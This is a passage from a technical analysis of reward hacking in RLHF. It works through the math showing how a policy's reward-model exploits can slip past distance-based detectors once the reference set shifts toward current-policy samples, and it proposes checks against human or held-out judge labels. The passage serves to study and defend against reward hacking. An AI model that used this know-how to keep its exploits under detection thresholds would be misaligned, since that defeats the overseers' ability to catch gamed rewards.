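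Suppose ordinary responses have mean 0 and variance 1 on some feature, and exploited ones have the same variance but a mean of $d$. If a fraction $q$ of the new samples are exploited, the new mean is $qd$ and the new variance is $1+q(1-q)d^2$. The centre of the exploited group then lies at a distance of

$$D = \frac{(1-q)\,d}{\sqrt{1+q(1-q)\,d^2}}.$$

For $d=10$, the distances are as follows.

| Exploited share of the new samples | Distance of a typical exploited response | Distance of a typical ordinary response |
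|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.85 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 2.85 |

At a share of 90%, the penalty pulls the policy towards the exploit and away from ordinary answers. Making the exploit more extreme doesn't make it much easier to detect, because $D$ can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is 3 at a share of 10%. With 128 features, the 1% cutoff on the squared distance is 168, and the other 127 features contribute about 127 of that. An exploit of this kind therefore falls below the cutoff on average once it makes up about 2.4% of the samples, however far it lies from the SFT outputs.

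No experiment tests this update to InfoRM, but *ARMOR* (2026) describes a similar failure with a KL penalty whose reference policy was the best model found so far. Even with $\beta$ raised to 0.1, training improved briefly and then became unstable. *ARMOR* attributes this to the policy collapsing onto shortcuts that the reference already contained, so the penalty hardly discouraged them.

Moving the reference policy needn't affect AdvPO's matrix or BSPO's behaviour policy, since both come from the labelled pairs. But AdvPO also uses reference responses as a baseline. If the developer keeps replacing them with fresh samples from the current policy, the average difference $g$ stays near zero, and so does the uncertainty penalty.

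### What to check before replacing an SFT-based set

The developer needs evidence that the reward model is accurate on current policy samples before using them to replace SFT outputs as the reference set. Neither a higher proxy reward nor a small distance from the latest reference is enough. Ackermann and colleagues measured accuracy directly by sampling pairs from the policy, labelling them with the gold model and computing the reward model's loss. Outside a simulation, the labels must come from people or a judge that the policy hasn't trained against. If the reward model agrees with about 70% of labels, 400 pairs give a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

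Some comparisons should pair the current policy's responses with the SFT model's. Pairs from the current policy alone can show whether the reward model ranks similar responses correctly, but not whether an error raises all their scores together. If the reward model strongly favours the new responses and annotators don't, the developer should keep the old reference samples.

An average over random samples can still miss a rare exploit, and 2.4% of 400 pairs is only about ten pairs. The developer should therefore also measure distances from the original SFT sample, and have annotators judge the responses that the old set flags but the new one would accept. If annotators confirm that the reward model scores these responses correctly, the old set was too narrow. Otherwise, the exploited responses must stay out of the new set, even if the policy now writes them often.
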